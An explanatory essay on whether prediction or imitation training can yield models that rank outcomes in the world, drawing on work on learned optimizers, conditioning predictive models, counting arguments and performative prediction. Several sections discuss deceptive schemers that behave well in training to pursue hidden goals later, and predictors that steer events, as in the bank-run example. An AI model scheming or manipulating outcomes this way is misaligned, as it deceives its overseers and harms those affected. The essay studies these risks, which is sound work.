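# Can training on prediction or imitation produce a model that searches over outcomes in the world?

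## What it would take for a predictor to rank outcomes

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most of a model's training is practice at predicting the next token in existing text. A related method, imitation learning, trains on recorded actions instead of recorded text.

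AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that search for whatever scores best on a goal, because such systems tend to find loopholes, which are options that score well but defeat the goal's purpose. Training on prediction might build a search process inside a network, even though a network that only predicts or copies seems to avoid this problem. That process might then choose among outputs by their effects on the world. Several separate things would have to be true for that to happen.

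### Scoring against a record

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, give the standard recipe. The network reads a passage up to some point and computes a probability for each possible next token. The training loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{recorded next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

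In one of their illustrations, a network predicts the word that follows "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, so it is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

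During this training, each step starts from the words of the original text, whatever the network predicted at the step before, a practice called teacher forcing. The network's predictions therefore never change what it reads next or anything outside the computer.

Developers then train the same network in two more stages. Instruction tuning applies the same prediction loss to a corpus of instructions and correct responses. Preference training instead rewards the network for producing the response that people marked as the better of two, often through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn reward. The argument that predictors are safe covers only the stages that use the prediction loss. The initial stage, which uses that loss, typically takes most of the computing power and data, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). In a discussion of his post *LLMs are still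 mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes guessed that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers takes about a fifth of the computing power. He had first guessed more than half, and he invited corrections.

In imitation learning, a learner gets a log of situations and what an expert did in each, and must match the expert from that log alone, without ever observing a reward (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The most common method, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction. In the version that Foster and colleagues analyse, the loss is minus the log of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, which is the language-model loss with actions in place of tokens. They test it on simulated walking, an Atari game and text generation.

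This loss leaves out how an action changes which situation comes next, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, and engineers usually discuss this as a defect. A network that copies a driver almost perfectly on the driver's own roads may therefore drift into situations that the log does not contain and drive badly there.

A predictor's failure to rank outcomes also seems to be an advantage for safety. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that algorithms that search for ways to fulfil an objective turn even mild goals into harsh ones: a goal of keeping a person happy leads towards drugging them, and a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. He treats imitation as a separate source of ability that does not bring this danger by default, because the people being imitated mostly do not behave that way. A network trained to imitate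 people would incur a higher loss wherever it used a clever trick that nobody in its training data had used.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor disinterested if it has no preference among the outcomes its predictions might bring about. They hope to achieve this by training only on a fixed record that the predictor's outputs never change. Their design requires much more than ordinary language model training does. For instance, it relabels most text as somebody's claim, so that the network does not treat it as plain fact. They think ordinary pretraining plausibly passes human drives on to the model.

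### The loss and the procedure that training finds

Everything above concerns the loss, which depends only on a network's outputs. Two networks can give the same probabilities on every passage in the training data but compute them in entirely different ways.

The vocabulary for that difference comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. The network it produces may or may not fit. If it does, it is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word it glosses as "below", as a counterpart to "meta". The objective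 the network uses to score candidates is the learned objective, which may differ from the training loss. "Learned optimizer" describes an algorithm that the network runs, and the paper warns against picturing a small agent inside the network.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and a designer searched among possible shapes to find one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Any object, including the cap, can be described as maximizing an objective that scores 1 for what the object actually does and 0 for anything else. The paper therefore defines an optimizer by its internal structure, not by how its behaviour looks from outside.

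A model's behaviour in training also doesn't show which objective it has, or whether it has one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger describes a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the network might head for the exit or for the arrow. Its behaviour in the small mazes is equally consistent with both objectives. It is also consistent with the network having no objective, only a set of heuristics.

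A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the input to an output without comparing candidates by their consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give the example of a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks purely from how they look on the board. Human players also use look-ahead, working out moves they will make later to decide which move to make now. In a network, look-ahead means internal computation about later steps that affects the choice of the present one. Look-ahead requires less than search, because a network could work out a single likely continuation and act on it without comparing it with an alternative.

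Hubinger and colleagues write that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists. In a footnote, they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent and unsafe objectives that mainly concern them.

### Three conditions

For a predictor to rank outcomes, all of the following would have to hold.

1. **Comparison.** On the way to its output, the network represents more than one candidate (a next word, a move, a plan) and evaluates them.
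2. **A learned objective.** What settles the comparison is a score that the network computes for each candidate by a standard represented inside it.
3. **Effects in the world.** The score depends on what the network's own calculations forecast would happen in the world, including what would happen as a result of its putting out that candidate.

Together these make up consequence-ranking, which means choosing among outputs by the states of the world one expects them to bring about. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI safety, describes much the same capacity as doing X because of a forecast that X leads to a preferred outcome Y. By that standard, a chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist, but its forecasts cover only the board. The worry about predictors concerns forecasts that also cover people and machines.

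Arbital also describes a case that only resembles ranking outcomes. A network that learned the video game Pong from reward may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. It may just repeat moves that used to win, without predicting their results. A system's ability to produce some outcome is therefore weak evidence that it ranks outcomes.

A model can also compare options against a learned objective without considering their effects on the world. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider a goal-directed process inside an imitator that chooses which calculations to run next, with accurate prediction as its goal. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do, but that model can be limited to how each calculation affects the prediction. The process may contain a great deal of information about the outside world, which helps it predict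 people, and still have no model of how its own choices would change that world. Cohen and Hutter think this narrow model is much more likely than one that includes effects on the world, because it is simpler and explains everything the process has observed so far equally well.

### A route-giver

Suppose developers train a network to give driving directions in one town, using recordings of drives made without the network's advice. At each junction, the network receives the destination and the current position and assigns a probability to each possible turn. The loss is minus the log of the probability it assigned to the turn the driver took.

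Such training might produce a network that follows rules, such as heading for the bridge when the destination is across the river, or avoiding the road past the school in the morning. With enough of these rules, the network predicts most turns well, but it doesn't compare routes and has no measure to compare them by. Its directions will probably be poor in a district that the log barely covers.

A map-searching network could reach a similar loss by a different method. It has learned a representation of the street plan, which it uses to lay out several routes to the destination, add up the length of each, and give a high probability to the first turn of the shortest. This predicts well because most drivers do take short routes. The network compares candidate routes by a learned objective, distance. If someone asks for a route between two addresses that no driver in the log connected, and the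 shortest route on the map crosses a private yard with a gate at each end, the network sends the car through the yard, even though no recorded driver did that.

The yard is a loophole in the learned objective, not in the training loss. If the log had contained that trip, the driver would have taken the road. A network that gave the yard a probability of 0.9 and the road 0.05 would then have had a loss of 3.0 at that junction, against about 0.05 for a network that gave the road 0.95, and gradient descent would have pushed the weights away from the yard. So the training loss doesn't reward tricks, but the map-searcher still finds one in a case the log doesn't cover.

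The map-searcher measures routes on a map, but it still does not rank outcomes in the world. It would give the same directions if the car had no fuel or if nobody were going to read them.

Suppose instead that the network forecasts what happens when someone drives a route, and ranks highest the route that gives the town the shortest average trip. If thousands of people use it, the forecast has to include the jams that its own advice would cause. This forecaster meets all three conditions. It may send some drivers the long way round to keep the bridge clear, which residents may welcome. But there are now loopholes in the world as well as on the map. For example, directions so discouraging that a driver gives up and goes home would remove a slow trip from the average, so a network that ranked routes by that average alone would rank those directions highly.

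On ordinary trips, the rule-follower, the map-searcher and the forecaster might all give the same directions. Telling them apart requires testing them on an unusual trip or examining their internal calculations.

Language models are a more complicated case than the route-giver because the text they predict is full of people with plans. In an example from Byrnes, a model continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. The aim belongs to the speaker in the text, and the network may have produced the line by heuristics alone. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish predicting an agent from being one. This distinction can become less clear, because a system that imitates a planner must, according to Arbital, represent planning somewhere inside itself, and because, as Byrnes points out, a model with access to tools turns its continuations into actions.

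### Two uses of "mesa-optimization"

Some machine-learning papers use "mesa-optimization" for something much tamer than a network with plans. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in sequences that simple simulated systems had generated. They conclude that the trained network, as it reads a sequence, fits a small model to it. In the simplest case the small model is a table of numbers Φ that turns each observation *s* into a guess at the next one, and the network's layers adjust Φ so as to lower the squared error on the part of the sequence already read:

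$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The network then applies the fitted Φ to the latest observation to get its prediction. Its weights stay fixed throughout, and Φ exists only in the temporary values the network computes as it reads. Von Oswald and colleagues took the term from Hubinger and colleagues to stress that training, not a designer, had produced this optimization.

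A route-giver of this kind would look at a driver's last ten trips, estimate how strongly the driver avoids toll roads, and use that to predict the eleventh trip. Its internal objective is to reduce the error on the ten trips. It meets the comparison condition only loosely, because it improves one setting of the small model step by step and need not compare several. The candidates are settings of the model, scored on data already in the prompt, and none represents an action in the world. Finding this kind of fitting inside a network trained on prediction is therefore evidence that the network has learned an objective, but not that it ranks consequences.

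## Arguments that prediction favours or disfavours internal search

If a network learns to search internally, it will be because searching helps it predict and gradient descent could reach search by small steps. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues addressed this question only in theory, partly because the tools for reading a network's internals were too weak to show whether any real network was an optimizer. Their arguments and those of others concern the first two conditions for ranking outcomes, which are that the network compares candidates and that it scores them by an objective of its own.

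### Search as a short program

A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game gains nothing from searching through possible moves. Chess has far too many positions for a few rules to be enough, but a fairly short program can play well from any position by searching through possible moves and their consequences.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may favour search because a search procedure is a compressed version of all the choices it would make. A network of limited size has to fit complicated behaviour into its weights, and neural networks also tend to learn simple functions. For example, a network trained on a single long maze could store every turn on the way out, or it could store a general method for solving mazes, which takes much less space. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, the result could be a network that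 can solve any maze, although it was trained on only one.

Their other argument concerns new situations. Training has to produce rules that work in every situation the network will meet, whereas a network that searches only has to find a good action for the situation in front of it. To compare the two, they measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different way of acting. Training supplies *P* bits in total. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching whenever it runs uses up *f*(*x*) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the *N* kinds. The effort that goes into any one situation is then

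$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and they assume that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest.

For illustration, let *P* be 1,000 bits, and let each bit of search take 50 bits of training to build. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits of tuning for each kind. A network with 10 bits of search uses 500 bits of training to build it, which leaves 50 bits of tuning for each kind and a total of 50 + 10 = 60, so the tuned rules do better. With 1,000 kinds, the tuned rules get 1 bit each and the searching network gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. In this version, search does better when *N* exceeds 50, the number of training bits needed to build one bit of search.

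Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and one of its assumptions fits ordinary text badly, because varied passages don't each need a completely different way of predicting. For example, learning once that plural subjects take plural verbs lowers the loss on almost every English passage. The toy model therefore gives more reason to expect search where each case really is new, as in the middle of a chess game or a proof, than across text in general.

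The same paper also gives a reason why training might not produce internal search. For many networks at the time, developers used vastly more computing to train the network than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this generally favoured doing the optimization in training, which would leave "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". In the formula, *P* is very large and the network's limited computing at run time limits *x*. The paper treats chess, Go and shogi as exceptions. The best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with a search that programmers had written by hand, and the paper suggests that a plain network could play chess well only by learning something like that search.

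Researchers could test the generalisation argument fairly directly by giving each network the same training budget, varying how many kinds of puzzle it trains on, and then trying it on kinds it has never seen. If the argument is right, networks trained on enough kinds should start to succeed on the new ones, and researchers should find them comparing options internally.

### What a search costs to run

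The compression argument treats a network like a computer program, but transformers lack some of the features that make programs short. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that information in a transformer passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, so the network can't loop. If a search has to score positions at five different stages, the network has to learn the scoring procedure separately for each one. A search that would be short as ordinary code then takes up much of the network. The fixed stack also puts a measurable limit on how many steps can follow one another in a forward pass, which is one run of the network from its input to the next token.

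Whether training produces a learned optimizer depends heavily on the kind of simplicity it favours. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because a network with little time to compute does better with answers worked out in advance. They also offer what they call a speculative conjecture that, among circuits of simple logic gates that solve a given problem, neither the one with the fewest layers nor the one with the fewest gates can be an optimizer.

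However, if a network does search despite a time penalty, it saves computation by scoring candidates with something easy to compute that usually goes along with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which gave people a dislike of pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Similarly, the map-searching route-giver scored routes by distance, which is quick to add up. Limits on running time therefore make learned optimizers less likely, but make those that do appear more likely to have an objective that doesn't match the training loss.

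Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a search algorithm by improving the weights a little at a time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that much of the algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all.

None of this rules out search altogether, because search need not mean listing moves and scoring each one. NicholasKees and janus describe how master chess players remember real positions by grouping pieces into familiar patterns, an advantage they lose when the pieces are placed at random. Working with patterns leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. Players also look for threats that any good plan must deal with, which rules out many moves at once. A network that searched this way might never represent a complete candidate move, so an experimenter who looked only for such moves could miss the search.

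The limit on steps also loosens when a model writes out a chain of thought, or reasoning before its answer, because each new token brings another forward pass and the text stores intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues argued more generally that being able to save and recall information favours learned optimizers, since it gives the network more time to finish a computation. With a chain of thought, though, some of the search may take place in the text, where people can read it.

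### Predicting people who plan

Text has a feature that mazes lack, which is that people who think ahead wrote a lot of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a network trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. He notes that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Someone can write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but to predict it a network has to factor the product, which is enormously harder when the primes are large. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what happened, while the network has to predict it. A writer may also spend hours on a text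 that the network must predict word by word, in a fixed number of steps for each word.

Discussion of the post on LessWrong narrowed what it establishes. Yudkowsky explained there that he was answering one particular argument, that imitation can't produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. One commenter objected that his examples concern the training task, while the title is about the trained networks. Another comment was that what the loss would reward "tells you very little about what the system will do", because any real network has limited resources. The prime numbers illustrate this too. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor the products of large ones, so its loss on those lines stays high.

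The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares AI with people to distinguish the task a system is trained on from the procedure it uses. People are predictors of their next sensory input in the same sense that language models are next-token predictors, yet few would conclude that people can't plan.

To show that a network plans, the argument must therefore claim that some text is hard to predict because of the planning behind it, not just that the task is hard. Chess is a clear example. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model trained to predict the next move in a game has an incentive to think about the future, because a strong player chose that move with later moves in mind. The loss measures only the prediction of the next move, but working out later moves can lower that loss. Hubinger and colleagues extend the idea to people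 in general, suggesting that predicting human behaviour might require running something similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives", and that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize.

Planning may also arise because a predictor has to choose what to compute. A network predicting the answer that a mathematician reaches after two weeks on a problem can't reproduce two weeks of thought, so it has to choose which parts of the problem to work on, and choosing well is a kind of planning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023) think every competent predictor will probably need to plan in this way. A system predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow can't model the whole world, so it must pick out the relevant parts. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this makes the predictor a learned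 optimizer "in some capacity". Cohen and Hutter described the same sort of process.

The opposing view is that a network can model planners without planning itself, just as a weather model can predict wind without producing any. It can often predict what people will say next from what similar people usually say in similar circumstances, and where people write down their reasoning, it can learn to copy the steps. This seems right for much everyday text but less convincing for a mathematician's writing, because the working may not appear on the page.

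Experiments can test the premise that predicting a planner well requires representing the plan, though good predictions alone can't settle it. Recorded games suit such tests because experimenters can work out which later moves a good player would have had in mind. They can look for representations of those moves inside a network that predicts the current move, alter them, and check whether the prediction changes.

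### Modelling a planner without sharing the goal

Even if a network represents other people's plans, it may not be trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky makes a related point with the example of an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. She can play the part, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself. By the same reasoning, a predictor needn't share the aims of the people it predicts.

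Hubinger and colleagues' 2023 proposal relies on the possibility of a model that chooses each output as the best available prediction and does nothing to make its later predictions easier. Such a model would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. *No, Really, It Predicts Next Tokens* argues that a network trained offline, on a fixed record and as a single system, is unlikely to contain an optimizer that pulls its output away from prediction. It considers it comparatively easy, however, for an "agentic mask" to form, meaning a predicted character whose words steer events when someone acts on them. People talking to the character might not care much whether the network itself has goals or is only predicting a character that does.

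In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter noted that text manipulating people into handing over control of the world would raise the loss, as would any other trick that isn't in the training data. The commenter made an exception for a network that expects its own output to appear in its training data. This penalty is a weaker safeguard on unusual prompts, which the training data doesn't cover.

One danger is that a network could plan well but be only fair at inferring what a person wants. If it predicts what an engineer will do by guessing the engineer's goal and then planning towards it, a slightly wrong guess may do no harm on familiar problems but could yield a competent plan for the wrong goal on an unfamiliar one. The map-searching route-giver made this mistake at the private yard. So a model with no aims of its own can still output a plan that exploits a loophole.

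People pursue long-term goals, so a network that predicts people well will need some of the abilities that long-term planning requires. Another danger is that later training may lead the model to use these abilities to pursue goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues think gradient descent might produce this change fairly easily, especially when reinforcement learning follows training on prediction.

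Experimenters could test whether a model is itself a planner or is modelling one by changing whose text it predicts. If they found where the network scores possible plans, they could have it continue a text by a cautious surgeon and then one by a reckless gambler. If the scores change with the character's aims, the network is probably modelling a planner. If some preference persists whoever the character is, even where it makes the predictions worse, that would suggest the network has its own objective.

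### Which objective is simplest

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also lists nine possibilities for what a very capable language model might be doing internally, and considers which of them training would favour. Hubinger and colleagues drop four. They drop a loose collection of heuristics because predicting agents such as humans should require some optimization. They drop a model of which tokens tend to follow which, and a model that imitates one person at a time, because they think good prediction requires a model of the wider world. They drop an agent that pursues a proxy for prediction, such as good grammar, because actual prediction would eventually outperform it.

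For each of the remaining five, they ask what the model keeps track of and how it turns that into an output.

| Candidate | What it keeps track of | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that minimizes the training loss | What would be in the training set | Picks the output with the lowest loss against that |
| Agent that maximizes long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period and their correct continuations | Picks a policy for the whole period, even if some predictions are poor |
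| Deceptive agent | Whatever its own goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips | Picks the output that leads to the most of it |
| General inductor | Every computable process that might be producing its data | Averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each process is |
| Predictive model of the world | A particular physical source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Gives the most likely next observation |

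Only the long-run maximizer and the deceptive agent choose outputs based on their consequences. The deceptive agent has a goal unrelated to prediction and predicts well during training only because this helps it later.

In their analysis, whether training would favour the deceptive agent depends on how much each candidate has to store beyond a good model of the world, which all of them need. A model that really aims to satisfy human preferences must store something that picks out those preferences, which are complicated. A deceptive agent can store a very simple goal and work out while running that it should behave well for now, which gives it an advantage when the intended goal is hard to describe. But prediction is easy to describe. Once a network models the world well, the instruction to minimize prediction loss should be "almost trivial to encode", so deception has little or no advantage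 in simplicity.

Hubinger and colleagues then raise a difficulty with their own argument. The model needs to store how the world gives rise to its data, which they compare to a camera, and there are many ways to extend a camera to new circumstances. For example, two websites could have produced the same text, or nobody may be collecting data any more. The simplest solution may be the general inductor, which considers every possible source. They worry that it might conclude that its data comes from a simulation and predict accordingly. Ruling out simulated sources takes extra information. A deceptive agent doesn't need that information, because it can choose whichever reading of the data serves its goal. But it needs a "camera" of its own, to tell how well its goal is going in any possible state of the world. The comparison then depends on which camera is simpler to specify, and they suggest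 collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible to favour the honest predictor.

This is a careful comparison of objectives, but it largely assumes search. All five candidates compute their outputs using what the paper calls relatively simple optimization procedures. The paper excludes heuristics by assuming that predicting people requires optimization, which is the disputed step in the argument from planners. It also considers only models capable enough to generalize to other mental tasks at a human level or above. Excluding heuristics would be less meaningful if, as some researchers think, a network's search is itself made of heuristics.

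Experimenters could test how a network generalises the "camera", meaning the procedure that collected its training data, without building anything dangerous. They could train a small network on data that two different procedures would have produced equally well, then test it on cases where the procedures disagree. Repeating this with procedures of varying complexity would show whether networks favour the one that is shorter to describe. Comparing a camera with a deceptive agent is much harder, because nobody knows how to measure the description length of a goal inside a network.

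### Counting possible goals

A related argument relies on counting possible goals. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considered schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue hidden goals later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. There are in that sense more possible schemers, so other things being equal one might expect training to produce one. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer give the possibility substantial weight, though he admitted that this version was "not especially principled".

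Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of them give wrong answers on other sums. A counting argument would therefore imply that the network memorizes its examples and fails on new sums, but it learns to add. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and these often lay close to the good networks in the space of possible weights. Gradient descent still produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

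They also doubt that a network would have a separate place to store a goal, because a planner that could pursue any goal would have to learn a lot that the present task doesn't need. And even a network with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any far-reaching way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second network, trained on past cases, picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the winning plan to be odd, such as one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to be a plot to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because nothing in the second network's training would give blackmail an extreme score. This is a good reason to doubt that a learned objective automatically extends to the whole world. It is less reassuring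 about loopholes, since the patient in the example still goes without surgery.

Steve Byrnes answered the parody in a comment on the essay. He argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A simple specification leaves many details free, so many different networks satisfy it. If one counts networks instead of functions, simple functions get higher counts, and counting correctly predicts that networks learn to add. This seems to rescue the form of argument, but observing that there are many bad goals is no longer enough. One also has to know which goals are simple for a real network.

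*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with an old puzzle about circles. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is one third if "random" means choosing two points on the edge, one half if it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the line at right angles through it, and one quarter if it means choosing the line's midpoint anywhere inside the circle. The essay argues that the same problem applies to the goals of future AI systems, because the result depends on whether one counts goals, programs or settings of the weights.

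A commenter replied that how one counts hardly matters if nearly every reasonable method makes friendly goals rare. The essay's writer answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA strings that would produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily enough. The writer still allows that counting provides some evidence, which goes further than Belrose and Pope, but gives a method of counting less weight the further it is from how training works.

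Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the network learn to go for it, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the new training data. The game was simple and the network had no reason to deceive anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a schemer, which would have collected the coin in either case.

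The counting argument also assumes traits that a network trained only to predict may not have. Every schemer it counts already has a long-term goal, understands that it is in training, and plans around that fact. Byrnes says he is assuming a powerful system with such abilities, and he agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if such schemers are "not really on the table for other reasons". Training on prediction somewhat favours modelling plans and favours adopting one much less, so the number of possible goals matters only if something else in the training first produces goal-seeking.

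## Whether the training loss rewards steering the world

Training could produce goal-seeking most directly by rewarding it. If a network got a lower loss whenever its outputs changed the world in some particular way, gradient descent would strengthen whatever produced those outputs, and forecasting their effects would help the network lower its loss. Whether training on prediction rewards goal-seeking in this way depends on where the data come from and which effects of an output influence the weight updates.

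### What the loss on each token can change

For a passage of *T* tokens, the training loss adds up the penalties for all of them:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the network's weights and *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Because of teacher forcing, every token in the formula comes from the recorded data.

Suppose a recorded passage says that a witness comes from Ljubljana and then describes the city. Text about Paris is more common, and so probably easier to predict. But giving "Paris" a high probability would raise the network's loss on the name without changing the text that follows, so the network would still have to predict a description of Ljubljana.

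The loss on later tokens affects earlier computations. At every token a transformer computes hidden states, lists of numbers that it can read again when it predicts later tokens. If computing something at the fifth token helps the model predict the twelfth, gradient descent can adjust the weights so that the model computes it, even if its prediction of the sixth gets slightly worse. Training can therefore reward a network for preparing for the text ahead, but the network's predictions during training don't change that text.

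When the network generates text, it reads its own earlier words, so an ability to prepare for later text may help it write towards a goal. Reinforcement learning, unlike prediction loss on a fixed record, gives an early word credit for making the rest of the response go well, because developers score a whole response that the network wrote. If the score depends on how a person or a computer system reacts, the network also gets credit for effects outside the text.

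### Data that the model has influenced

People may act on a network's predictions, and developers may later train it on what happened. The average loss then changes in one place:

$$L_{\text{offline}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(z;\theta)] \qquad\qquad L_{\text{influenced}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

In both formulas, *z* is one example, such as a text and the token that followed it, and ℓ is the loss on that example. In offline training, the examples come from a fixed distribution *D*. In the influenced loss, they come from *D*(θ), which depends on the deployed model. A model can lower the offline loss only by predicting better, but it can also lower the influenced loss by making the world easier to predict.

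Predictions of this kind are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff graduate much more often than students just above it, so a low prediction makes a student more likely to graduate.

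### A bank run

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the published probability is under 0.5, most customers stay calm and the true probability of a run is 0.2. If it is 0.5 or more, many panic and the true probability is 0.9.

When the announced probability is *p* and the true one is *q*, the expected loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). This gives:

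| Announced probability | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Announcing 0.2 and announcing 0.9 are both accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. A system that ranks announcements by the loss they lead to will choose 0.9, which makes a run likely, because an event is easier to predict when it is closer to certain.

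The system would choose whichever announcement gives the lowest loss, whether or not it causes a bank run. If a calm announcement reduced the true probability of a run to 0.05, the loss for announcing 0.05 would be 0.20, and the same system would choose the calm announcement. How much harm such a system does depends on which futures are easy to predict.

A discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests keeping the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases like this one, where at least two reports would be accurate. If only one would be, an honest predictor has no choice to make, but a system that ranks outcomes may not report honestly. Suppose instead that the true probability of a run is 0.3 plus half the announced probability. The only accurate announcement is 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.67. Announcing 0.82 raises the true probability to 0.71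 and reduces the expected loss to 0.64. The announcement is less accurate, but the run becomes predictable enough to more than offset the inaccuracy.

A strictly proper scoring rule gives honest predictions the best expected score as long as predictions don't affect events. The log loss used for language models is equivalent to such a rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, proves that when predictions can affect events, every such rule has situations in which a dishonest report scores best even though exactly one honest report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how predictions influence events, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, apart from extreme reports that rule out some outcome. In simulations with random influences on events with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring report was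 on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities in Euclidean distance.

### What repeated training settles on

These results describe a system that minimizes the influenced loss. Ordinary training on influenced data does something else, which the gradient makes clear. Writing *D*(*z*; θ) for the probability of example *z* when the developers have deployed the model θ,

$$\nabla L_{\text{influenced}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\nabla \ell(z;\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla \log D(z;\theta)]$$

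The left-hand term changes the predictions to fit the data, and the right-hand term changes which data come in. Developers who collect examples and then run gradient descent on them compute only the left-hand term, because the examples are already fixed. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes this as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of the world, meaning that the updates treat the state of the world as given even though the model helped bring it about.

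In the bank example, if a model starts by announcing 0.3, runs happen 20% of the time and training moves the announcement down to 0.2. If it starts at 0.6, runs happen 90% of the time and training moves it up to 0.9. In both cases, the announcement then stops changing. A model at 0.2 does not reach 0.9, where the loss is lower, because small steps in that direction raise the loss, which reaches 0.68 along the way. Even the full gradient would get stuck here, because the announcement's effect on customers changes only at the threshold. A method that tried out whole announcements and compared their losses would find 0.9.

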